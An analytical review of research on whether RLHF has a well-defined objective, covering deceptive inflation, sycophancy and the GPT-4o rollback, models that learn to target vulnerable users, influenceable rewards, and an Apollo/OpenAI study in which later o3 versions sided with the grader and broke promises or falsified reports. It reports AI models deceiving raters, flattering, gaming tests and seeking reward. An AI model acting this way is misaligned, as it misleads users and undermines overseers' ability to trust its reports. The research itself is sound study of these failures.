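The evaluators' standards did not change in this experiment, because they wanted correct answers throughout, and the same person would presumably have given the same verdict on the same output in either month. The policy found outputs that people misjudge when they evaluate quickly, much as a policy can find answers that a reward model scores too highly. So there can still be an objective when a policy misleads its raters, but we need to specify whether it is correctness or the verdict people reach in three minutes.

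In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons about a mathematical account of this problem that Emmons wrote with Leon Lang and others. It covers raters who see only part of what a system does. Emmons gives the example of a child who would rather go out and play, but whose parents want a clean house. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which Emmons calls deceptive inflation. The child can also keep carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents notice the work, even though this is slower and interrupts their television. Emmons calls this overjustification.

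The parents' estimate of the job can be split up as follows:

estimate = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose cleaning the house properly is worth 10, but the parents miss some of the work and estimate it at 8. Sweeping dirt under the couch is worth 4 and parading the broom is worth 9, but the parents estimate both at 9. A child who wants the highest estimate will choose either of these over proper cleaning.

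By the main theorem, a policy that earns the highest estimate but is not truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Its true value is lower than the best policy's but its estimate is at least as high, so raters must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. A system can meet these definitions without understanding its raters, since it could find the behaviour by trial and error.

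The account depends on there being a true value independent of what the raters believe. It describes well how a policy can depart from that value, but we can't use it to find the value if all we have is the raters' verdicts.

### Flattery

Flattery is harder to classify, because people may enjoy it even when they know it is flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied one measurable form, agreement with a user's false belief. They added a wrong guess from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

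Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Training against the reward model has a similar effect, and even a slight preference for agreement among raters can be enough to produce it. Suppose raters prefer agreement 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁵, or about 148. A starting model that agrees with a false belief half the time would end up agreeing 99% of the time, while one that agreed only once in 10,000 times would still agree in less than 2% of cases.

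Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt, either because they find a supportive answer kinder, even if they know the belief is false, or because they share the mistake. The researchers conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, this bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

They also say that an automatic checker that favoured wrong answers would be a specification failure, whereas a reward model that favours agreement reproduces what people prefer. That seems right if the raters' verdicts are the objective. But the researchers also propose a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the gap. Someone has to decide which beliefs are false before applying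 the penalty, so a team that uses it is no longer training on the raters' verdicts alone.

OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

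Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, largely because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

Users rated the updated GPT-4o above the previous version, so OpenAI was not treating those ratings as its objective when it withdrew the update. The episode is weaker evidence that the model changed what users wanted, because they may have already liked flattery. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to ask the same people to rate the same answers before and after using the new model for several weeks. OpenAI did concede in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on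 short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A policy can also learn to flatter only the people who respond to flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The study shows that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people. It also suggests that a team could test a model on dozens of typical users and see nothing wrong.

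### Changes in the raters themselves

There is less evidence that training changes what real raters want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF (2025)* reports that watching a single video of an agent's behaviour significantly shifted people's preferences about what the agent should do. It recommends showing raters such videos because those who know what an agent can do give more useful preferences. For example, a short route along a cliff is a good choice only for an agent that won't fall off.

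This resembles the virtual dog experiment, in which a dog's earlier behaviour affected how people rated its next step. In both cases people had learned something about the agent, and their underlying values may have stayed the same. The paper distinguishes calibration from manipulation by whether the videos accurately represent the agent's behaviour. A video of its three best runs would also shift preferences, but would leave raters with a false belief.

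Raters can also hand their work to an AI system, which can then influence the ratings without persuading anyone. Suppose a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits whichever one it picks. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the policy, each round of training changes the grader for the next round. AI graders tend to favour their own work, so a policy trained on these verdicts could be rewarded for resembling its earlier version. If the team knew about this, it could freeze one version of the chatbot and treat it as part of the grader, but otherwise it would record the verdicts as human.

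None of the experiments above tracked real people's tastes over several rounds of training. Whether there would still be an objective if those tastes changed is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have a framework for it.

### Stable and optimal policies

A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's model therefore helps produce the data later used to test it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model θ, and use this to define two kinds of success.

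A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. A team that deployed a stable model, collected new data and retrained would get the same model back. A model is optimal, by contrast, if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the data from its own deployment.

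In RLHF, the system being trained can influence its raters when a team collects new verdicts on each policy. Wolf and colleagues' study of repeated rounds excluded this influence because it used a frozen gold model in place of human raters. Their finding that later rounds reduce over-optimisation may not hold for raters whose standards change.

A simple example shows what can happen. Suppose policies differ only in how much they flatter, and call this level θ. Raters who are used to flattery at level r score a policy at

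−(θ − 1 − r/2)² + r/4

These raters most prefer a flattery level of 1 + r/2, so the more flattery they are used to, the more they want. The final term, r/4, raises their ratings of every policy.

Fresh raters, with r = 0, want level 1, so the team trains a policy at level 1 and deploys it. Once raters are used to level 1, they want 1.5. The team retrains at 1.5, and once raters are used to that, they want 1.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to level 2, which is the stable policy because raters who are used to level 2 want exactly level 2.

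To find the optimal policy, we have to score each policy by the raters it produces. Setting r equal to θ gives

−(θ/2 − 1)² + θ/4

which is highest at θ = 2.5. The stable and optimal policies are therefore different, and fresh raters would choose neither:

| Policy's level of flattery | Score from fresh raters | Score from raters used to level 2 | Score from raters used to this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
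| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

Each column gives every policy one score, including policies that nobody has trained. So the system's influence on its raters doesn't by itself rule out a function from policies to scores. But there are several such functions, and they rank the policies differently. The policy at level 1 comes first in one column and last in the other two.

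Which function drives training depends on how the team trains. Repeated retraining doesn't target 2.5, because each round fits the policy to what the current raters want without accounting for the effect on the next round. If a team deployed a policy at 2.5, its raters would come to want 2.25, and retraining would move the policy away from 2.5. A system that learned continuously from returning users might reach 2.5, because it would receive the more generous ratings that its own flattery had produced.

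The type of rating also matters. The difference between 2 and 2.5 comes entirely from the r/4, which is the same for any two answers a rater compares. A team that collects only comparisons would never see it, so they would have no reason to prefer 2.5, but a team that collects thumbs-up ratings or scores out of five might.

### When retraining does not settle

In the example, retraining settles because raters' tastes move only half as far as the policy does. If raters accustomed to a flattery level of r instead wanted 1 + 1.5r, successive rounds would produce levels of 1, 2.5, 4.75 and about 8.1, and flattery would increase without limit.

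Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The stable and optimal models are then also close together. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, say that these restrictions often don't hold in practice because people tend to act on thresholds. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20% reacts very differently to predictions of 19% and 21%. With thresholds, there may be no stable model. For example, raters might want flattery at level 1 until they are used to a level of at least 0.5, then tire of it and want none. No policy can then match the preference it produces, because any level below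 0.5 leads raters to want 1 and any level of 0.5 or more leads them to want 0.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the team choose at random among several models. In the last example, the team could flip a coin between levels 0.49 and 0.51. If a rater's loss is the squared distance between the model's level and the level they want, the average loss is 0.51², or about 0.26. The best single level for the same mixture of raters is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the coin flip is very nearly stable. Nearly stable mixtures of models always exist, however strongly the models affect the data.

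Their new method finds a stable point in far fewer deployments than earlier methods when the team wants high accuracy. But the number of deployments still grows with the number of adjustable parameters, and a large language model has billions. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which such models don't have. Even a stable point is a poor substitute for an objective, because retraining can stop where raters have become used to something bad.

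*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), extends the framework to systems whose policy changes both the rewards and the way the environment responds. In one of their examples, a policy chooses action a with probability θ and otherwise chooses action b. The rewards are

a: 1/2 − εθ

b: 1/2 + εθ

Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. But with ε at 0.2, a policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, for an average of 0.525. With human raters, this corresponds to occasionally giving a poor answer so that the other answers look better. If we scored policies by the ratings they end up with, this policy would beat always choosing b, although few designers would want it.

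### Raters with a history

All of this assumes that a policy always produces the same raters. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times leads to the same distribution of data. People often violate this assumption because they remember earlier models.

Suppose raters get used to the most flattering policy they have seen and stay used to it. A policy at flattery level 1 scores 0 if they have seen nothing more flattering, but −0.5 if an earlier version reached level 2. No function of the policy alone can return both numbers, so the third column of the table no longer exists in this case. We could still score the whole course of training, including every version the raters saw, but that score evaluates the team's decisions over the project rather than the final model.

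This problem is less serious if the effects fade. Suppose raters' expectations moved halfway towards the current policy each month. Raters used to level 2 would be at 1.5 after a month with a level-1 policy, then 1.25, and eventually very close to 1. The team could define the policy's score as the value it settles at. It could also hire new raters for every round, so that the column for fresh raters applies again. That is practical with a few dozen contractors, but a company can't replace all its users, and even new contractors may have spent years using chatbots.

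### Whose evaluation should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare ways of choosing among these scores. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system moves between states by taking actions and a single reward function scores each step. They then add the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

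In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. The total depends on which of Bob's views are used to judge the system's behaviour: it is −300 by his original views, 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) by the views he holds at each moment, and 300 by the views he ends up with.

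Recording Bob's cognitive state as part of the situation doesn't settle the matter, because we still have to decide which of his reward functions to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding:

| Whose evaluation counts | What influence this can reward, or what it gives up |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment (real-time reward) | Making the person easier to please later |
| The person at the end (final reward) | Any influence that improves the last opinion |
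| The person at the start (initial reward) | Keeping the person from changing their mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system (natural shifts) | Some influence remains, and the system gets no credit for helping people improve their views |
| The person at each moment, but only for policies that leave their natural development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
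| The person now, for the next step only (myopic reward) | Quick influence with delayed costs, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers consider correct (privileged reward) | Influence that serves that version, even if it changes the person into someone else |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Only influence that all versions accept, which may be none |

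Carroll and colleagues show that training a system to serve a person's initial views does not safely remove its incentive to influence those views. They adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial views will push him into poetry and keep him there, although this changes his views and he will be miserable by his later standards.

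Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. Under real-time reward, a system gains from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter horizon would protect him. However, a shorter horizon would encourage clickbait, which gets more clicks today but loses users' trust. Only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account.

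It is also unclear which of the eight objectives RLHF uses. Carroll and colleagues list InstructGPT's method under both final reward, because raters judge answers after reading them, and myopic reward. They add that learning a reward model and then optimising it can be seen as initial reward, because it freezes the preferences people had when the team collected the data. Each reading describes part of the process, and the engineers could train the model without choosing between them.

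The last row of the table comes closest to avoiding a choice between versions of the person, but in Bob's case the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

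### Objectives that a learner cannot steer

Another approach is to keep the policy from benefiting from its influence on raters. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it, and defines two conditions on this learning. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's choices can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts the agent can't control, so the agent's actions can help it discover the reward function without changing it.

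The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with the banker's goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the doctor's goal.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child will learn the same fact from either one. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother, because banker is the easier goal. This holds even if asking her lowers the score by 1 point under both goals, since 9 points as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor.

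If each parent independently has a one-half chance of saying "banker", the process is unriggable, because the child has the same chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. But it is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent decides the answer when the parents disagree.

An agent can gain by changing its objective even when the learning process is unriggable. In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is meant to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that its goal is a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent gains by making the swap.

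The researchers also trained agents in a small grid world based on the parents. One agent faced a mother who would always say "banker". It walked over to ask her before collecting its money, because only hearing her answer would settle its goal. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. Another agent faced parents who would both say "doctor". It avoided asking and went for the money, since remaining uncertain gave it half credit for being a banker. It scored 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the doctor's goal, the correct one.

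In the flattery example, scoring a policy with the raters it has influenced makes the process riggable, because more flattery makes raters more generous. Scoring every policy with fresh raters makes the process uninfluenceable, if the raters really are fresh. The best level of flattery is then 1. Defining the objective by a harmless default policy, as the same paper proposes, gives this protection more generally.

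A standard based on raters who never used the system excludes the system's bad influence, but it also leaves out anything useful they would have learned from it. Designers could instead define the standard as what well-informed raters would say, but they would then have to distinguish informing a rater from manipulating one.

They also have to make these decisions before training begins. The paper warns that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect those people. RLHF teams rely on being able to make such changes when they notice a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

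## Does it matter if no single thing is the objective?

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without first settling what the update's objective had been. The company believed that a reward based on users' ratings had helped make the model flatter people, and that was enough reason to act. Perhaps developers seldom need a training specification and only need to know what their feedback did to the model. Alignment researchers disagree about how much developers would lose without a specification.

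### Sorting failures by their causes

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo keeps the distinction between the two but defines it by the causes of misalignment. The usual way to tell them apart is to apply the original reward function to the situation where the model failed. Ngo thinks this works when the new situation resembles training, but not when it is so different that even human evaluators could extend the reward function in several reasonable ways.

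He therefore looks for the causes of the failure in the rewards the model received during training and in its inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how it generalises from them. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is outer if correcting a few verdicts would have been enough, and inner if almost no correction would have helped.

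This question is still counterfactual, but it is about the model rather than the rater, and developers can answer it by changing the rewards and retraining. By this test, the CoinRun failure is inner, because no change to the reward for finishing a level could have separated "get the coin" from "go right". The policies' refusal to discuss yogurt is an outer failure, because a better harmlessness reward would probably have prevented it.

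Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for AI that learns the way brains do, classifies misalignment by whether training ever rewarded bad behavior. He calls it outer misalignment if the system was rewarded for doing something its designers didn't want, and inner misalignment if it was rewarded for doing what they wanted but did it for the wrong reasons. One of his examples of outer misalignment, in *Reward Function Design*, is a model that gets points for passing unit tests and replaces the tests with a command that always returns "true". His example of inner misalignment is the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would score taking it as good.

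Applying Byrnes's definition requires a record of what training rewarded and a judgement about whether the designers wanted it, but not a rule that scores behaviour nobody rated. Under this definition, both versions of Shah's pull-request story are inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded useless code in training.

Shah objects that Byrnes would have to say how many bad verdicts make a failure outer. This is a serious problem with human raters, who disagree so often that any large set of their verdicts contains many the designers would reject. Some bad feedback therefore precedes every failure. Ngo's version allows for degrees, but a failure may have no main cause. Suppose developers could have prevented a failure either by correcting 1% of the verdicts or by adding 2% more prompts of an unusual kind. Both explanations are true, and the choice between them depends more on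 which repair is easier than on what went wrong.

Ngo also concedes that his boundary moves as developers get better at assigning rewards. At present they mostly reward behaviour. If they could reliably reward or penalise what happens inside a network, they could penalise an AI that writes useful code while planning to take over, and its failure would then count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because an outer failure is easier to see and fix. He puts reward tampering in a third category because neither label seems right for it, and the human farms arguably belong there too.

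### Defining good feedback

Shah would rather stop sorting failures into outer and inner alignment. He thinks the two concepts are useful mainly as parts of a plan, which he restates in three steps. Developers first choose a definition of good feedback. They then build a process that gives such feedback on any situation and action. Finally, they search for new situations in which the model would act badly, and fix these failures by adding the situations to training or changing the model's architecture.

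The definition in the first step determines which category a problem falls into. Suppose a rater approves two programs. One is useful, but the model wrote it to win the programmers' trust so that it could betray them later. The other contains a fault that the rater did not find in ten minutes of testing.

| Definition of good feedback | Approving the useful program from a deceptive model | Approving the program with a hidden fault |
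|---|---|---|
| Reward programs that work | Good feedback | Bad feedback |
| Reward programs that work and that the model wrote for the right reasons | Bad feedback | Bad feedback |
| Reward programs in which a rater finds no fault in ten minutes | Good feedback | Good feedback |

Bad feedback is a fault in the second step, so the developers need better raters, more time, or tools for inspecting the model's reasoning. If the feedback was good and the model later causes harm, the fault is in the third step, and the developers need to find more situations like the one where it failed. A team that adopts the second definition has to detect deception before it can give good feedback, although many researchers would call deception an inner alignment problem.

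One might object that this brings back the specification under another name, since a definition of good feedback that covered every situation and action would be one. But Shah's plan doesn't need so complete a definition. A team needs feedback only on the situations it trains on, and it can extend its definition when the search produces a case that the definition doesn't cover. People still have to decide the new case, but they can do so openly, with a concrete example in front of them, and don't have to pretend that earlier training had already settled it.

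The search is the weaker part of the plan. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well in every situation the developers try. A penalty can also come too late, as Byrnes points out, if a system has already copied itself out of the lab or edited its own reward function.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner rejects the assumption, mostly unquestioned in the other proposals, that a training signal should express what the designers want. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a loss function to a chisel. Each reward or loss changes the network slightly and strengthens some of its ways of responding. In his view, a loss function doesn't have to resemble the goals it produces, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

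He gives the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give the dog a treat whenever it lifts its front paws off the ground. If the treats were the specification, a dog that spent all day lifting its paws would be ideal. The trainer doesn't want that, and will stop rewarding paw-lifting once the dog can do more.

If Turner is right, most of the five tests no longer matter. Feedback must still drive training, but it can change from week to week and leave most behaviour unscored. Raters can also raise their standards as a model improves, as good trainers do.

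Turner also thinks that a model which fully adopted its training objective would be dangerous. Suppose an agent wants an expert to give its diamond-making plans the highest possible rating. It has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. An agent that wants diamonds has no such reason, since a plan that only looks good produces no diamonds. Developers who aim for an agent that wants high ratings therefore need a rating procedure that a very capable system can't trick, and Turner thinks finding one may be harder than alignment.

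Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain's reward system shapes what we value, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to get more reward. Turner contrasts him with a woman, described in a 1986 journal article, who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, neglecting her family and hygiene. On Turner's account, friendship and patriotism exist because people did not learn to pursue reward itself.

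The human case shows that good values can develop under a reward signal that doesn't express them. It is much weaker evidence that developers could produce such values on purpose, since the same reward system also shapes cruel people. Developers also know little about how a given set of rewards will change a network's goals.

In a related reply to Turner, Ngo agreed that developers ultimately care about how the model thinks, but argued that improving the rewards is a very good way to influence this, and one of the few they have. Turner answered that he had little idea which changes to a reward would produce better thinking. This doubt is fair for any particular improvement, but it applies equally to Turner's own proposal, which also works by choosing rewards.

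The two views may be less opposed than they sound. Turner reports that Shah likes to compare the chisel view to quantum mechanics, and the idea that training produces high-reward models to Newtonian mechanics. The chisel view is more accurate but harder to reason with. The simpler view still predicts a great deal, including that training a policy against a reward model will usually raise its score. Developers can therefore accept that feedback need not express their goal and still want to know which behaviour it favours.

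### An objective that only people know

The last position is that there is still an objective, but it is found in people rather than in the feedback process. Feedback is then evidence about what they want, as in Coyne's evidence role. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the person's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

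Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a standard definition. At each step t, the person and the assistant both act, and both receive the reward

R(s, h, a; θ)

where s is the situation, h is the person's action, a is the assistant's action, and θ stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ, and the assistant sees only the situations and actions so far. The two try to make the expected value of

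R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

as large as possible, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a coding task, for example, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

The assistant's success depends on θ, not on what the person says about its work, so it gains nothing by tricking the person into a good rating. It also has a reason to ask questions when unsure. As a specification, θ does well on the five tests, but largely because the definition assumes a fixed goal that the assistant can't influence. Someone like Bob, whose view of conspiracy theory videos changes as he watches them, has no single θ in this sense.

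Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they have in mind. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player placed or broke 158 blocks and the pair completed 80%. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But every game had a definite house as its goal, and few requests to a chatbot have a θ that is so easy to define.

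Even with a definite goal, computing how best to pursue it is hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated interactions in which the person sees something the assistant doesn't. They give efficient methods whose results approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have achieved, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

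### Learning from raters who make mistakes

To learn θ from what people do, an assistant needs a model of how their goals lead to their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the meaning of one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If the model of the person is wrong, the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

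Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that a rater values accuracy or flattery. It assumes that a rater who values accuracy picks the more flattering of two answers 20% of the time, and one who values flattery picks it 80% of the time. The rater picks the more flattering answer in 6 of 10 comparisons. Each flattering choice multiplies the odds that the rater values flattery by four, and each other choice divides them by four, so the odds become 4², or 16 to 1.

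But perhaps hurried raters who value accuracy pick the flattering answer 60% of the time, because it sounds more confident. An assistant that knew this would conclude the opposite from the same ten verdicts, with odds of nearly 3 to 1 that the rater values accuracy. Collecting more verdicts would make the first assistant more confident in its mistake. After 100 comparisons with the same split, it would put the odds at about a trillion to one that the rater values flattery.

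Anca Dragan, who helped to introduce assistance games, made the general point in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She recommends that systems stay uncertain about what people want, which helps when a pattern in the feedback is accidental. For instance, a slight liking for emojis shouldn't convince a model that more emojis are always better. But if the feedback is systematically biased, she said, an uncertain system will still draw very bad conclusions. In one of her examples, a model hacks a full restaurant's booking system to give the user someone else's table. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

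In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. They discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and raters approved. Standard training treats this as approval for putting the hand in front of the ball. If we know what the raters believed, we can treat it as approval for grasping.

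In their mathematical account, a rater cares about certain features of behaviour, and two sums matter:

true value = sum of (amount of each feature really present × its worth to the rater)

rating = sum of (amount the rater believes is present × its worth to the rater)

If the developers know the rater's beliefs, they can infer the worth of each feature from the ratings, though not always completely. Suppose the rater cares about grasping and gentleness, and in every video believes that the hand either grasped the ball gently or did neither. A rating of 10 then shows only that the two features are worth 10 together. A rough grasp might be worth 10 or −10. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all the videos cover the combinations of features that can occur.

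They accept that nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly, since we don't even have a list of the features people care about. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to build a broader model of those beliefs that includes the true one as a special case. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper contains no experiment on it.

Raters can also have accurate beliefs and still give misleading verdicts, because people can choose something for its consequences rather than for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

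They use a simple environment to show how much harm this confusion can do. A waiting state is worth 0, a chore is worth −1 and a goal is worth a large amount, say 20. Finishing the chore leads to the goal, which returns the system to waiting. If waiting lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose people approve of the chore because of what it leads to, and the learned reward for it is +1. Under the learned reward, repeating the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying at the chore forever earns 1 per step. A system that maximises the learned reward will therefore never reach the goal, and its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst result possible.

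Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of reward learning makes this mistake when people compare single steps with the future in mind but the method assumes they ignore it. With unlimited data, the method then learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. If people compare longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. The proof of severe harm covers only the simple environment, though the researchers expect similar problems wherever valuable states are hard to revisit and merely promising ones are easy to stay in.

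These results show that developers can't recover the objective from verdicts alone, though they don't refute the claim that it lies in people. A hurried rater who values accuracy and an unhurried one who mildly enjoys flattery may give identical verdicts, so someone has to choose a model of how the rater judges before the verdicts can count as evidence for either goal.

### Which authority o3 learned to follow

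Whatever developers take the objective to be, training produces a model that follows something. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether four versions of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, or the people the grader was supposed to serve (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The versions came from different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

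A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and developers agree, so the researchers had to make the two conflict. They could have described the grader's preferences in a prompt, but capable models often suspect that such a prompt is a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the work, gives an example of what a prompt can reveal. When a user asked for an odd number and stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones, the model returned 4.

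To change the models' beliefs without a prompt, the researchers trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

(how often the first copy writes compact lists) − (how often the second copy does)

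A model's score is positive if it follows the grader and negative if it follows users. Each copy had to learn about both parties because, in earlier trials, models that had read about only one party's preference inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers did this for three harmless features of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 trained copies of each version of o3. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Scores changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

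A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
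| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Of the two versions, the late one was more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators. This is close to Byrnes's worry that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught.

The method probably measures something real. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please one authority, it usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had separately trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average score in the grader's favour rose from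 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

Training seems to have favoured whatever the grader rewards over what the developers intend. When the researchers changed the models' beliefs without giving new rewards, the models changed their behaviour to suit the grader described in the documents, so they were not simply repeating what had earned rewards in the past. In Carlsmith's terms, this looks more like pursuing a changeable reward process than a fixed one. It counts somewhat against Turner's expectation that models probably won't end up mainly pursuing reward, though a model can follow a grader's taste in code without caring about reward most.

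Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know why the models follow the grader. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The documents never mentioned some authorities that might matter more, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

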